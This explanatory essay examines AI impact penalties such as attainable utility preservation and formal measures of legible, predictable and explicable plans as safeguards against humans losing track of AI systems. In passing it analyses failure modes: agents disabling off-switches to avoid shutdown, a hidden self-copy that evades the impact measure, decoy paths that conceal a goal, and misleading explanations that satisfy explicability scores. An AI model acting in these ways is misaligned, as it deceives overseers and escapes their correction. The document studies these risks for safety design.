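# Penalties for illegible and unpredictable plans as a complement to AI impact penalties

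## Impact penalties and the loss of understanding they can miss

An impact penalty reduces an AI agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world, or changes what is still achievable in it. AI safety researchers proposed such penalties as a safeguard against badly specified goals. If the designers have left something important out of the goal, an agent that avoids large changes should at least leave them able to correct the mistake. But people could gradually stop understanding what AI systems are doing, and lose the ability to steer them, without any one agent making a large change that the penalty would catch. A possible remedy is a second penalty on plans that human observers cannot predict or evaluate.

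The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, improves by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in every state it might meet, while a plan is one particular sequence of actions. The agent looks for the policy that earns the most reward over time. A penalty is a negative term in the reward. It discourages an action without prohibiting it, so the agent will still do something harmful if the reward for the task outweighs the penalty.

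### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of an error in its reward function. The designers can fix the reward function immediately, but the equipment stays broken. The paper's penalty, attainable utility preservation (AUP), is based on the observation that such damage interferes with many goals at once. A broken machine, for example, interferes with making every product it could have made. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue a range of arbitrary goals will therefore tend to preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has managed to specify it.

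To turn this into a formula, the designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions, numbered 1 to *n*. The agent does not pursue these goals and uses them only as yardsticks. For each of them, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent could expect under goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and from then on pursued that goal as well as possible. With $\varnothing$ standing for doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes:

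$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

*R* is the task reward and λ is a weight that the designers choose. The fraction is the average change in the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, divided by the average ability it would have after doing nothing. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each with a value of 10 after inaction. An action that lowers one value to 8 and leaves the other alone changes the total by 2 out of 20. With λ = 0.67, the default in the paper's experiments, the penalty is 0.067. Gains count as much as losses, so an action that raises the two values to 16 and 14 has a penalty of 0.335.

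Penalizing an agent for becoming more capable discourages it from avoiding shutdown. If the designers are about to switch the agent off, hiding from them would improve its prospects of achieving almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. Relative reachability, an earlier penalty from Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, by contrast penalizes only decreases in how easily the agent can reach the various states of the world.

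"Compared with doing nothing" also needs a definition, since the choice of baseline affects behaviour. If the baseline is the starting state, the penalty includes changes that would have happened anyway, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If the baseline is the world as it would be had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Turner and colleagues therefore used the stepwise baseline in the formula above, which at each step compares acting with not acting from the current state.

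The stepwise baseline handles delayed effects badly unless designers modify it. Suppose an agent will be shut down in two steps unless it disables its off-switch, and the only auxiliary goal is staying on. If the agent does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch a moment later, so the formula gives a difference of only 1 between disabling it now and waiting. Comparing disabling the switch with actually being shut down would give 250, using the paper's discount factor of 0.996. Designers can fix this by using a model of the world to look several steps ahead, with the agent inactive after its first action, and comparing the agent's abilities at the end.

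The method worked in small grid environments, where as few as five random auxiliary goals produced cautious behaviour, although the version without a world model failed the off-switch test for the reason just given. The experiments also show why the penalty reduces capability. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could pursue none of its auxiliary goals, so success incurred the full penalty and the net reward was 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished the task. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, a game with randomly generated levels in which damage spreads over time, and used a single auxiliary reward that a neural network had derived from random exploration. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ during operation, which yields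 statistical guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

### The 2018 exchange about low-impact catastrophes

"Impact Measure Desiderata", which Alex Turner posted in 2018, the year before the AUP paper, lists sixteen properties that a good impact measure should have. Rohin Shah, who both summarised the post and argued with it, described the measure in *Alignment Newsletter #23* (2018) as a second level of safety in case researchers fail to give an AI system the right values. That purpose explains the most contested property on the list, that the measure should be value-agnostic. A measure that relied on a learned model of human values would fail in the very situation it was meant for. None of the sixteen properties requires that people be able to follow what the agent is doing.

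Shah also wanted the measure to rule out every extinction scenario while still letting AI do most of what people already used it for, and he doubted that any value-agnostic measure could do both. He gave the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. If people had prized human superiority at games very highly, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. It is hard to see how a measure could permit AlphaGo in the actual world and forbid it in that one without some knowledge of what people value.

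Turner answered that a low-impact agent could beat people at Go and leave them able to win again, for instance by switching the agent off. He argued that real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals, and that human goals do not have the form "never lose even once". Wei Dai, another participant, thought some human goals might have that form, such as "Never cause an instance of extreme suffering", where a single violation cannot be undone.

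Shah's general claim was that either impact depends on human values, or an impact measure will fail to prevent some catastrophe or will stop the AI from doing anything useful. He illustrated the last possibility with a deliberately silly example. If the task can never be worth more than 1, a flat penalty of 2 for anything except inaction guarantees safety and satisfies nearly everything on Turner's list, but the agent does nothing. Shah said elsewhere that he believed the claim but had not proved it. Krakovna came to a similar view about part of it. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, the host Daniel Filan pointed out that ordinary actions change the weather a year later, which probably should not count as a side effect, whereas deliberately steering a hurricane into a major city should. Krakovna replied that a measure both value-agnostic and useful in the way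 researchers want is probably impossible.

In 2018, Turner replied to Shah that anyone who thought objective impact insufficient should first describe a terrible scenario in which objective impact is low. He had yet to see one, though he allowed that they could exist. One commenter proposed an agent that releases a hidden copy of itself onto the internet, where the copy gathers unused resources and cancels out every effect that the impact measure would register. Turner thought AUP would catch this, since releasing such a copy changes how much power an arbitrary goal-seeker would have. The two did not settle the matter, but in any case the scenario depends on an agent that exploits an imperfect measure.

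Paul Christiano's answer did not depend on such a flaw, and Turner later reproduced it under Christiano's name in *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*. Christiano said people would want advanced AI to help them design and enforce agreements, negotiate, improve institutions and manage the effects of AI itself. He thought the most likely terrible outcome would grow out of that same work. In this scenario, AI makes the world change faster and become more complicated, with "humans having less and less of a handle on what is going on". People have to rely on AI to get anything done, and so give up the choice of where they are going. They cannot pause for long to take stock because they do not trust everyone else to pause too. This might end in a sudden disaster, but Christiano expected the world to drift off course over months or years. He then asked in what sense this outcome involves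 more objective impact than the behaviour people had intended.

He did think low-impact methods would suit a world that had the technology for radical change, had collectively decided not to use it, and mainly feared that someone would use it by accident. He considered that situation coherent to plan for, but unlikely and unprecedented.

Turner replied that a good measure would limit how far each agent could push the world in any direction and keep people from being surprised by a jump in any single agent's capabilities. Both effects would slow the process down. Low impact might also make useful oracles possible. These are AI systems that only answer technical questions, and researchers could use them to work on the rest of the alignment problem. He acknowledged that using the oracles' answers would not itself be low-impact, at least on a naive reading, but said he hoped to find a way around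 this.

The reply has some force, because people who are falling behind are better off if events move more slowly. But the question was about understanding, and the reply offers only a limit on change, which applies to one agent at a time. Turner wanted the combined effect of many agents to stay within the sum of their separate budgets, but he described this as a property a good measure would have and did not claim to have shown it. Even then, the sum over a very large number of agents could be large. A slowdown also requires nearly everyone to accept the penalty. In *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, Turner listed competitive pressure among the grounds for doubt and wrote that the first developer to drop the penalty or loosen it too far "ends the game". The same list includes Christiano's worry about gradual drift.

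In July 2020 Turner added a note to the original post saying he no longer endorsed this way of grading impact measures and pointing readers to a later series of essays, "Reframing Impact". He had come to think it better to look directly at how designers specify a goal, watch the agent and correct it, though he also wrote that Shah's three criteria (independence from human values, safety and usefulness) were about right. Christiano's question does not depend on the retracted checklist, and it applies just as well to AUP.

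### Changing the world and losing track of it

Every Q-value in the AUP formula measures what the agent could achieve, so changes in what people know or could find out affect the penalty only when they alter the agent's own prospects. Suppose an agent that orders medicines for a hospital replaces a simple reordering rule, which the pharmacists could check by hand, with one that uses thousands of variables. The same medicines still arrive on the same days at the same cost. Stock, budget and the agent's ability to pursue other goals barely change, so the impact penalty is close to zero, but the pharmacists can no longer tell a sensible order from a mistaken one. Conversely, an action can have a large impact without confusing anyone, as when a robot crew demolishes a condemned building on the announced day.

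AUP does offer some indirect protection. Turner argued in the same discussion that an AUP agent has a strong incentive not to change the likelihood that people will keep it running, because that likelihood affects nearly all of its auxiliary goals. If pharmacists cannot spot errors, they are less likely to switch the agent off, which improves its ability to achieve those goals and so raises the penalty. The size of the increase depends on how well the agent predicts their reaction, and in a gradual decline each step changes the likelihood of shutdown only slightly. The stepwise baseline also compares each action with doing nothing from that point on, so the agent's hundredth opaque rule is compared with a hospital that already runs on ninety-nine of them. The agent incurs a small penalty at each step, and the improvement in its task reward may well outweigh it.

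Raising λ would not solve this because, as Christiano's question implies, negotiating agreements and reforming institutions are large changes by design. A weight high enough to prevent the drift he described would probably rule out that work as well. The work and the drift differ in whether people can still follow and judge events, which is separate from the size of the change. A loss of understanding that the agent's objective did not specify is an epistemic side effect, a change in what someone knows or believes. Designers could in principle penalize it separately, for example with a surprise penalty on plans that an observer would have considered improbable. The remaining questions are whether a second penalty, on what observers cannot predict or evaluate, would cover the gap left by the first, and how much useful work the agent would have to give up to satisfy it.

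## Formal definitions of legible, predictable and explicable behaviour

To penalize plans that people find hard to follow, designers need a numerical measure of how well people understand and anticipate them. Robotics researchers developed several such measures because people working beside a robot arm need to anticipate where it will reach next. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) argues that legible motion, which makes a robot's intentions clear, is different from predictable motion, which is unsurprising, and that the two properties often conflict. Earlier work had often assumed that predictable motion was also legible.

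Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) set out the mathematics at length in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, starting from inferences people make about one another. Someone who sees a colleague pour coffee beans into a grinder infers that the colleague wants coffee. Someone who already knows the colleague wants coffee expects the beans to go into the grinder. Legible behaviour makes it easy to infer the goal from the action, while predictable behaviour matches the action an observer infers from the goal. The two can differ, as they do in handwriting. People write legibly when others have to read the result, but a friend who opened someone's diary would predict the usual scrawl.

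### Predictability

Dragan and Srinivasa assume that observers expect efficiency. Psychologists call this the principle of rational action, and experiments suggest that even infants apply it, to robots as well as to people. Dragan and Srinivasa model the observer's idea of efficiency as a cost function, *C*, which gives every path a positive number, with lower numbers for more efficient paths. If the observer expects a robot's hand to go straight to the object it will grasp, *C* could be the length of the path. They mostly use half the squared speed, added up over the whole motion, which also gives a straight line the lowest cost. *C* describes what the observer thinks the robot is trying to minimize, and the robot's actual cost function may be different.

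The path that the observer expects is then the cheapest one that reaches the goal. Any other path, written ξ, is less predictable the more it costs:

$$\text{Predictability}(\xi) = \exp(-C[\xi])$$

The score lies between 0 and 1, and each extra unit of cost multiplies it by about 0.37. The exponential form reflects that people are not surprised by a path slightly worse than the best one, but consider large detours very unlikely.

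The negative logarithm of the score is *C* itself, so using it as a penalty would discourage whatever the observer regards as waste, such as a delivery robot's detour to the server room on its way to the post room. It would not discourage efficient harm. If *C* measures only time, for example, sweeping the glasses onto the floor may be the most predictable way for a robot to clear a table.

The result also depends on which behaviour designers score. The hospital agent's opaque reordering rule leaves the deliveries unchanged, so if designers score the deliveries, the rule is exactly as predictable as the simple one it replaced. The new rule could change the penalty only if designers scored the ordering decisions themselves and had some model of what decisions the pharmacists expect.

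The formula also assumes that the observer knows the optimal path. That is reasonable for a hand reaching across a table. But in a plan with thousands of steps, the optimal sequence may be one that no person would think of, and the formula would still give it the highest score. In *Explicability?* (2018), Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues surveyed research on interpretable behaviour and noted that nearly all of it assumed perfectly rational observers. For an agent that plans much better than people do, this assumption leaves out the gap in understanding that a second penalty is supposed to measure.

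### Legibility

Dragan and Srinivasa define legibility in terms of how an observer would guess the robot's goal partway through its motion. The robot has moved from its start *S* to a point *Q*, and the observer has a list of goals the robot might be pursuing. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, the probability of a goal given this path is proportional to the goal's prior probability multiplied by the probability of seeing the path if the robot had that goal.

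To calculate the probability of the path, they give every complete path a weight of exp(−*C*). They add up the weights of all the paths to the goal that begin with the observed part, and divide by the total for all paths from *S* to the goal. These sums are hard to compute, so they approximate each one using its cheapest path. The result is:

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\exp\left(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}] - V_G(Q)\right)}{\exp\left(-V_G(S)\right)}\,P(G)$$

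Here $V_G(Q)$ and $V_G(S)$ are the lowest costs of reaching goal *G* from *Q* and from the start, and *Z* makes the probabilities of all the listed goals add up to 1. The numerator depends on the total cost of reaching *G* via the observed path, and the denominator depends on the lowest cost of reaching *G* from the start. A goal becomes probable when the observed path is close to an efficient way of reaching it.

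Suppose there are two equally likely goals, each with an optimal path cost of 10 from the start. The robot takes a direct path to its true goal. After a cost of 4, it needs another 6 to reach that goal or 6.5 to reach the other. The total for the true goal is 10, which equals the optimal cost, so that goal scores exp(0) = 1. The total for the other goal is 10.5, which is 0.5 above the optimal cost, so it scores exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.61. The observer therefore gives the true goal a probability of 1 / 1.61 ≈ 0.62.

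Now suppose the robot exaggerates by curving away from the other goal. Its path so far has a cost of 4.5, and the remaining cost is 6 to the true goal and 8 to the other. The totals of 10.5 and 12.5 give scores of 0.61 and 0.08, so the probability of the true goal rises to 0.88. But the whole path now has a cost of 10.5 instead of 10, which multiplies its predictability by exp(−0.5), a fall of 39%.

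Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) still use this formula in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*. They point out that a path can become more legible by being more likely under the true goal or less likely under the other goals. The exaggerated path became less likely under both goals, but its likelihood fell much more under the wrong one.

The cost already spent counts equally against every goal and cancels out when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. With equal priors and equal starting costs, only the difference between the remaining costs matters. This difference is 0.5 on the direct path and 2 on the exaggerated one. The robot can therefore waste any amount of effort, provided that the waste takes it further from the wrong goal than from the right one. Dragan and Srinivasa showed that maximizing legibility can make motion arbitrarily unpredictable. They imposed an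 upper limit on *C* and tested it with volunteers.

The legibility of a complete path is an average of the true goal's probability over the duration of the motion:

$$\text{Legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^{*} \mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\,f(t)\,dt}{\int f(t)\,dt}$$

*G*\* is the true goal, and *f*(*t*) is a weight that favours early moments, when the observer still has time to act on what the motion reveals. One such weight is *T* − *t* for a motion that lasts until time *T*, which makes the first half of the motion count for three quarters of the score. If the observer gives the true goal a probability of 0.9 throughout the first half and 0.5 throughout the second, the path scores 0.8. If the halves are reversed, it scores 0.6, though the plain average is 0.7 in both cases.

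When the true goal lies between two others, the direct path is already the most legible, because curving to either side would suggest one of the other goals.

Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, extended the idea from motion to task plans, which are sequences of separate actions such as fetching and delivering. Their score is a weighted average over the plan's openings (its first action, its first two actions, and so on). To judge how well an opening fits a goal, they divide the cost of the best plan for that goal by the cost of the best plan for it that includes the observed actions. They found that legible plans were generally less efficient, but by how much varied between planning problems.

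They also emphasize that the robot must compute all this from its estimate of how the observer pictures the robot. In their phrasing, the robot thinks that the observer thinks that the robot's goal is *G*. If the estimate is poor, a plan can score well and still confuse the observer.

A penalty on illegible plans would discourage an agent from keeping its purpose ambiguous until late in the plan. For example, a purchasing agent would lose reward for stockpiling materials that suited several very different projects. Unfortunately, a lot of sensible preparation also fits that description. The penalty would not restrain an agent whose harmful goal was obvious from the start. It would not help the pharmacists either, because they already know that the agent's goal is to keep the hospital supplied. When the list contains only one goal, the formula gives that goal a probability of 1 whatever the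 agent does. A legibility penalty helps people know an agent's goal, but in many workplaces the difficulty is understanding how the agent is pursuing it.

### When the true goal is not on the observer's list

*Z* adds up scores only for the goals that the observer has thought of. If the true goal is not among them, it has no probability to average, so legibility is undefined. The probabilities of the wrong goals still add up to 1, and the observer can become almost certain of one of them.

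Chakraborti and colleagues relax the requirement slightly, so that the list must include something that corresponds to the goal, but not necessarily the exact goal. An observer who considers only "fetching a drink" and "fetching the mail" can still understand a robot that is fetching coffee for one particular person. A goal nobody anticipated is much harder to match to anything on the list. Observers are especially unlikely to have listed a goal that an agent acquired through a mistake in its specification.

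The calculation also requires the true goal. An agent with a badly specified objective has access to the goal it is pursuing and could supply it, but an agent that misreports its goal could earn a high score for a false one. Yammanuru and colleagues define illegibility as 1 minus legibility, and one of their strategies replaces the real goal in the legibility formula with a decoy. The robot first moves towards the decoy clearly enough to convince the observer, then turns towards its real goal. Chakraborti and colleagues also describe hiding a goal as the inverse of the legibility problem, so a planner that can either reveal or hide its goal has most of what it needs to do the other.

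### Explicability as distance from an expected plan

It is fairly safe to assume that people expect a hand to move across a table in a straight line. Expectations about larger tasks vary more and depend on what people believe the machine can do. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an autonomous car that changes lanes with sharp, precisely calculated movements. These movements may be the best choice given the car's sensors and steering, but a passenger who thinks the car drives like a person will find them reckless.

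They give the robot two planning models: its own, and an estimate of the one in the observer's mind. Each lists the available actions, what each action requires, what it changes and what it costs. The expected plans are the cheapest ones in the observer's version. An explicable plan, written π, reaches the goal while minimizing the sum of its real cost and its distance from an expected plan:

$$\min_{\pi}\; c(\pi) + \delta(\pi, \pi_{\text{expected}})$$

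The robot cannot simply carry out the plan the observer expects, because the observer may be wrong about the robot's abilities and the plan may be impossible or far too inefficient.

Kulkarni and colleagues combine three measures of the distance between the robot's plan and the plan the observer expects. The simplest compares the sets of actions in the two plans. If the observer expects four actions and the robot performs three of them plus one substitute, the plans share three of five distinct actions, and the distance is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. The other two compare the states the plans pass through and the links by which one action makes the next possible. The researchers asked people to mark each action in sample plans as explicable or not, and fitted a statistical model that predicts the share of explicable actions from the three distances.

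That share can go down as well as up during a plan. In their example, a car turns left, parks, and only then switches on its left indicator. The first two actions make sense to other drivers, but the third does not, so the score drops from 1 to 2/3.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning around human expectations, gives a more general definition that compares the agent's plan only with the nearest plan the observer expects. The agent therefore does not have to guess which of several normal ways of doing a task the observer has in mind.

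A penalty on distance would discourage the sharp lane change, but it would equally discourage any plan that relies on abilities people do not know the agent has. This is one way the penalty makes the agent less capable, since such plans may be the reason for using it at all. The distance also barely reflects how much an unexpected action matters. If two plans of 100 distinct actions differ in a single one, the action distance is only about 0.02, whether the robot has switched on an indicator at the wrong moment or disabled an alarm. Comparing states would help if the change persisted through the rest of the plan. An expected action adds no distance, even if it does harm.

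### The hypothesis that the agent is doing something unknown

Explicability measured as a distance between plans is hard to combine with legibility measured as a probability of goals, because the two are on different scales. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) puts them on one scale by adding a catch-all hypothesis to the observer's list. The observer considers several models of the robot, each with its own goals, abilities and costs. The catch-all model, $\mathcal{M}^0$, represents the possibility that the robot has malfunctioned or is doing something the observer does not know about. It assigns the same small probability to every possible behaviour, as if the robot acted at random, and the observer initially considers it less likely than the other models.

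After seeing some behaviour $\hat\tau$, the observer updates all these probabilities. Explicability is proportional to the total probability of the models other than $\mathcal{M}^0$:

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat\tau) \propto \sum_{\mathcal{M} \neq \mathcal{M}^0} P(\mathcal{M} \mid \hat\tau)$$

$\mathcal{M}^0$ hardly matters when the behaviour is reasonably likely under some ordinary model. If the behaviour is very unlikely under all the ordinary models, $\mathcal{M}^0$ becomes the most probable model, because it still assigns the behaviour the same small probability.

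To show the effect in the two-goal example, suppose $\mathcal{M}^0$ always scores 0.01 on the scale where a perfectly efficient path towards a goal scores 1. We also add an extreme path on which the robot has already spent 10 and would need to spend 6 more to reach its true goal or 12 more to reach the other. The resulting values are as follows, with explicability taken as the combined probability of the two goals.

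| Path | Probability of the true goal, two goals only | Probability of the true goal, with $\mathcal{M}^0$ | Explicability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Exaggerated | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Extreme | 0.998 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The extreme path looks like the clearest possible signal until the catch-all is added, after which the observer mostly concludes that something is wrong. Moderate exaggeration loses almost no legibility when the catch-all is added.

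Sreedharan and colleagues make the same point with an office robot that can move left, right and down but never up. The floor manager believes it is delivering either coffee or mail. The robot can take a long detour to a position from which it can no longer reach the mail, which makes the coffee goal very legible under the older definition. A real manager would wonder whether the robot was emptying the bins or had broken down. Earlier definitions gave such explanations zero probability because they assumed the observer was certain that the true explanation was on a known list. In the revised account, legibility is the probability the observer gives to the ordinary models that share the robot's true goal, so an inexplicable plan is also illegible. The true model no longer has to be on the list, but the robot cannot score highly if no listed model has the right goal.

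The older distance measure is a special case of the Bayesian one. It applies when the observer has one ordinary model besides $\mathcal{M}^0$, sees the whole plan and expects a plan's probability under the ordinary model to fall exponentially with its excess cost over the best plan. That excess cost serves as the distance. The Bayesian version also accounts for a plan's alternatives, which a distance cannot do. Two plans can be equally far from the ideal, yet the one with many better alternatives is more surprising, because those alternatives take up more of the probability.

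A penalty on inexplicable plans would discourage behaviour that leaves people with no idea what is going on, so it addresses the concern about lost understanding more directly than a penalty on illegible plans alone. Its weakness, which Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge, is that a false explanation satisfies it as well as a true one. When the observer does not consider the robot's real model, the robot is most explicable when it behaves as one of the wrong models would, which reinforces the observer's mistake. They compare this to telling white lies. An agent could limit the deception by choosing, among the plans that are best by its own model, the one that best fits the observer's expectations, which they describe as lying only by omission.

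The observer's explanation can also be empty. A pharmacist might come to believe that the ordering system takes account of things no human can see. This belief is compatible with any order but makes none very likely. If the observer model includes it as an ordinary hypothesis, explicability stays high even though the pharmacist no longer understands the system. Designers would have to classify such beliefs as forms of $\mathcal{M}^0$, but the formula includes no rule for doing so.

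Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that people will need explicable behaviour less as they get used to an agent's quirks, and Sreedharan and colleagues mention a proposal that inexplicable behaviour surprises people less once they have seen something similar. If the observer model is updated to reflect these changes, the penalty will shrink as people get used to behaviour they never understood. The stepwise baseline in attainable utility preservation has much the same defect, as in the example of the hospital's hundredth opaque rule.

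### Foreseeing the rest of a plan

Dragan and Srinivasa score the predictability of a whole path before the robot has moved. In practice people often watch the beginning and then try to anticipate what follows. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, therefore defined *t*-predictability, the probability that an observer who knows the overall goal and has seen the first *t* actions will correctly infer all the remaining ones:

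$$\mathcal{P}_t = P(a_{t+1},\ldots,a_T \mid S, G, a_1,\ldots,a_t)$$

When *t* is 0, this is predictability in the original sense. They contrast *t*-predictability with legibility using a household robot that picks up a knife while someone is cooking dinner. The cook can infer from legible behaviour that the robot is going to slice vegetables, and from *t*-predictable behaviour the order in which it will slice them.

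In one of their examples, a robot must visit five numbered targets. The shortest route begins at target 5, which makes 4 the obvious next stop but leaves the order of the other three unclear. If the robot takes a longer route that begins at target 1, people can be fairly sure that it will continue through 2, 3, 4 and 5.

Fisac and colleagues assume that the observer considers lower-cost continuations exponentially more likely. Suppose one opening leaves three ways to finish, with costs of 5, 5.2 and 5.3. If each extra unit of cost divides a continuation's weight by *e* (about 2.72), the lowest-cost continuation has a probability of only 0.39. If another opening leaves continuations with costs of 6, 9 and 9.5, the lowest-cost one has a probability of 0.93. The second opening scores better even though its remaining actions cost more. The cost of the opening itself does not affect the score.

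Sreedharan and colleagues use essentially the same definition but let the observer be uncertain about the robot's model. They define predictability as the probability, across all the models the observer considers, that the rest of the plan will be the one the robot intends. They note that a plan's opening can be unlikely even when it makes the rest predictable. In their office example, one five-step opening is highly predictable in this sense but neither explicable nor legible. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* uses a simpler score, inversely proportional to the number of possible ways to complete the plan.

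A penalty on low predictability of this kind would discourage plans that leave people unsure what the agent will do next. It would permit a strange or damaging opening if the rest of the plan clearly followed from it. It would also permit harm that people can foresee but not prevent. An agent can even improve its score by closing off alternatives, because its actions are easiest to predict when it has only one way to continue. The office robot's detour gained legibility in a similar way, by putting the mail out of reach. An impact penalty such as attainable utility preservation would usefully complement this one, since closing off alternatives often changes what the agent could achieve under other goals.

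### How the properties come apart

Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate the differences with a robot on a grid that cannot move backwards. If several equally short routes lead to a known goal, each is explicable, but the observer cannot predict which one the robot will take. If the robot takes a longer route because its arm might hit a wall, an observer who does not know about the arm finds the route inexplicable, but may be able to predict the robot's next moves after a few steps. An agent penalised for lacking only one of these properties can therefore do badly on the others.

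*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* describes a general planning problem that can produce all three kinds of behaviour, depending on its settings. The agent behaves explicably when the observer's list contains one ordinary model and $\mathcal{M}^0$, and the agent maximizes the probability of the ordinary model. The agent behaves legibly when $\mathcal{M}^0$ has a prior probability of zero and the agent maximizes the combined probability of all the models that share its goal. The agent behaves predictably when $\mathcal{M}^0$ also has a prior of zero, but the agent chooses opening actions whose continuations the observer considers likely.

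The same book distinguishes behaviour that conforms to what people already believe from behaviour that changes what they believe, for example through a revealing movement or a spoken explanation. A penalty based on any of these scores gives an agent reason to conform to people's beliefs or to change them. An accurate explanation would reduce the penalty and leave people better informed, but a misleading one could reduce it just as much, because explicability requires only that the observer has an explanation, true or not.

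Chakraborti and colleagues point out that an agent may be pursuing a different goal and still achieve the expected one in the expected way. Its behaviour would then score well for both predictability and explicability, even though the observer is wrong about its goal. If the agent's other goal is harmful and leaves no visible trace in the plan, neither score will reveal it.

Expecting a plan is also different from approving of it. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish what people want a machine to do from what they think it will do. They warn that experiments can easily confuse the two, because volunteers asked to mark unexpected steps in a plan may mark unwelcome ones instead. The difference matters for a penalty. If residents have learned that a factory's control system releases waste into the river every Friday night, the next release is predictable and explicable, and its purpose is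 clear, but the residents may still be unable to tell whether the amount is safe. That would take something closer to checkability, which researchers have studied mainly by training language models to produce answers that a weaker checker can evaluate.

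## Adding a penalty for surprising plans to an impact penalty

The simplest way to combine the two penalties is to subtract both from the value of the task. The score of a plan π is then:

$$\text{Score}(\pi) = V(\pi) - \lambda\,I(\pi) - \mu\,S(\pi), \qquad S(\pi) = -\log_2 P(\pi)$$

*V* is the plan's value for the task, and *I* is its impact, which designers could measure with attainable utility preservation. *P* is the probability that the observer model assigns to the plan before the agent starts, and *S* is the resulting surprise in bits. A plan with a probability of 1 has a surprise of 0 bits, and each halving of the probability adds 1 bit. The weight μ is how much task value the agent should give up to avoid one bit of surprise.

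This formula is an illustration, not a published standard. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* contains a similar weighted sum, but without a term for impact.

### Four plans for a hospital

Suppose the hospital's ordering agent must choose a plan for next year. Plan A adjusts the reordering rule that the pharmacists already use. Plan B replaces it with the opaque rule, which this time also saves money. Plan C moves most of the stock to a regional warehouse, a large change that the managers have discussed for months. Plan D changes nothing. The numbers are invented.

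| Plan | *V* | *I* | Probability | *S* | Impact penalty only (λ = 1, μ = 0) | Surprise penalty only (λ = 0, μ = 1) | Both (λ = 1, μ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (familiar) | 10 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 9 | 9 | **8** |
| B (opaque) | 14 | 1 | 1/64 | 6 | **13** | 8 | 7 |
| C (large but expected) | 16 | 8 | 1/4 | 2 | 8 | **14** | 6 |
| D (do nothing) | 0 | 0 | 15/64 | 2.09 | 0 | −2.09 | −2.09 |

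With the impact penalty alone, the agent picks B. With the surprise penalty alone it picks C, and with both it picks A.

With the impact penalty alone, the agent never picks A, because B has the same impact and a higher value. It picks C when λ is below about 0.29, B when λ is between that and 14, and inaction when λ is above 14. With the surprise penalty alone, it would pick A only at a weight above 6.

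With λ fixed at 1, A scores 9 − μ and B scores 13 − 6μ, so the agent switches from B to A when μ passes 0.8. In this example, the surprise penalty reduces the agent's capability by lowering the task value it achieves from 14 to 10. Raising μ further does not lower the task value again, because A remains the best plan.

Plan D has no impact, but it has a surprise of 2.09 bits because the pharmacists expect the agent to change something. An impact penalty such as attainable utility preservation never penalizes inaction, so the agent can always fall back on it. A surprise penalty makes inaction less attractive wherever people expect action. With μ at 0, the agent stops acting when λ reaches 14, but with μ at 10, it prefers A to inaction until λ passes 20.9. A heavy surprise weight can therefore make an agent less cautious about its impact. Designers could exempt inaction from the surprise penalty,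 which makes sense for an agent that people may want to stop at any time, but less sense if inaction would leave a ward without medicines that everyone expected to arrive.

### Explaining a plan instead of giving it up

An agent can also reduce the penalty by changing what people expect. Suppose it explains the opaque rule to the pharmacists beforehand, and they now give A a probability of 1/4, B 1/2, and C and D 1/8 each. With both weights at 1, A scores 7, B 12, C 5 and D −3. The agent picks B, and the hospital recovers the 4 units of value it had lost. The best score has risen from 8 to 12, so the explanation is worth giving if doing so subtracts less than 4 units from the score.

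The weighted sum in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* builds this choice into the planning. The agent selects a plan π and an explanation $\mathcal{E}$ together, so as to minimize:

$$\alpha\,C(\pi) + \beta\,C(\mathcal{E}) + \gamma\,C_{IE}(\pi,\ \mathcal{M}^R_h + \mathcal{E})$$

The first term is the cost of the plan and the second is the cost of the explanation. The third penalizes the plan for how inexplicable it remains after the explanation corrects the observer's model of the robot, $\mathcal{M}^R_h$.

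The book's example is a rescue robot in a damaged building, whose commander has an outdated map. The commander believes that one corridor is clear and that fire has blocked another, but the first is blocked and the second is clear. A third passage is full of rubble, which the robot can remove with extra effort. If sending messages takes a great deal of effort, the robot sends none and clears the rubble, since that is the closest it can come to what the commander expects. If it reports that the first corridor is blocked, clearing the rubble becomes exactly what the commander would expect. If it reports both facts, it can take its best route without surprising the commander.

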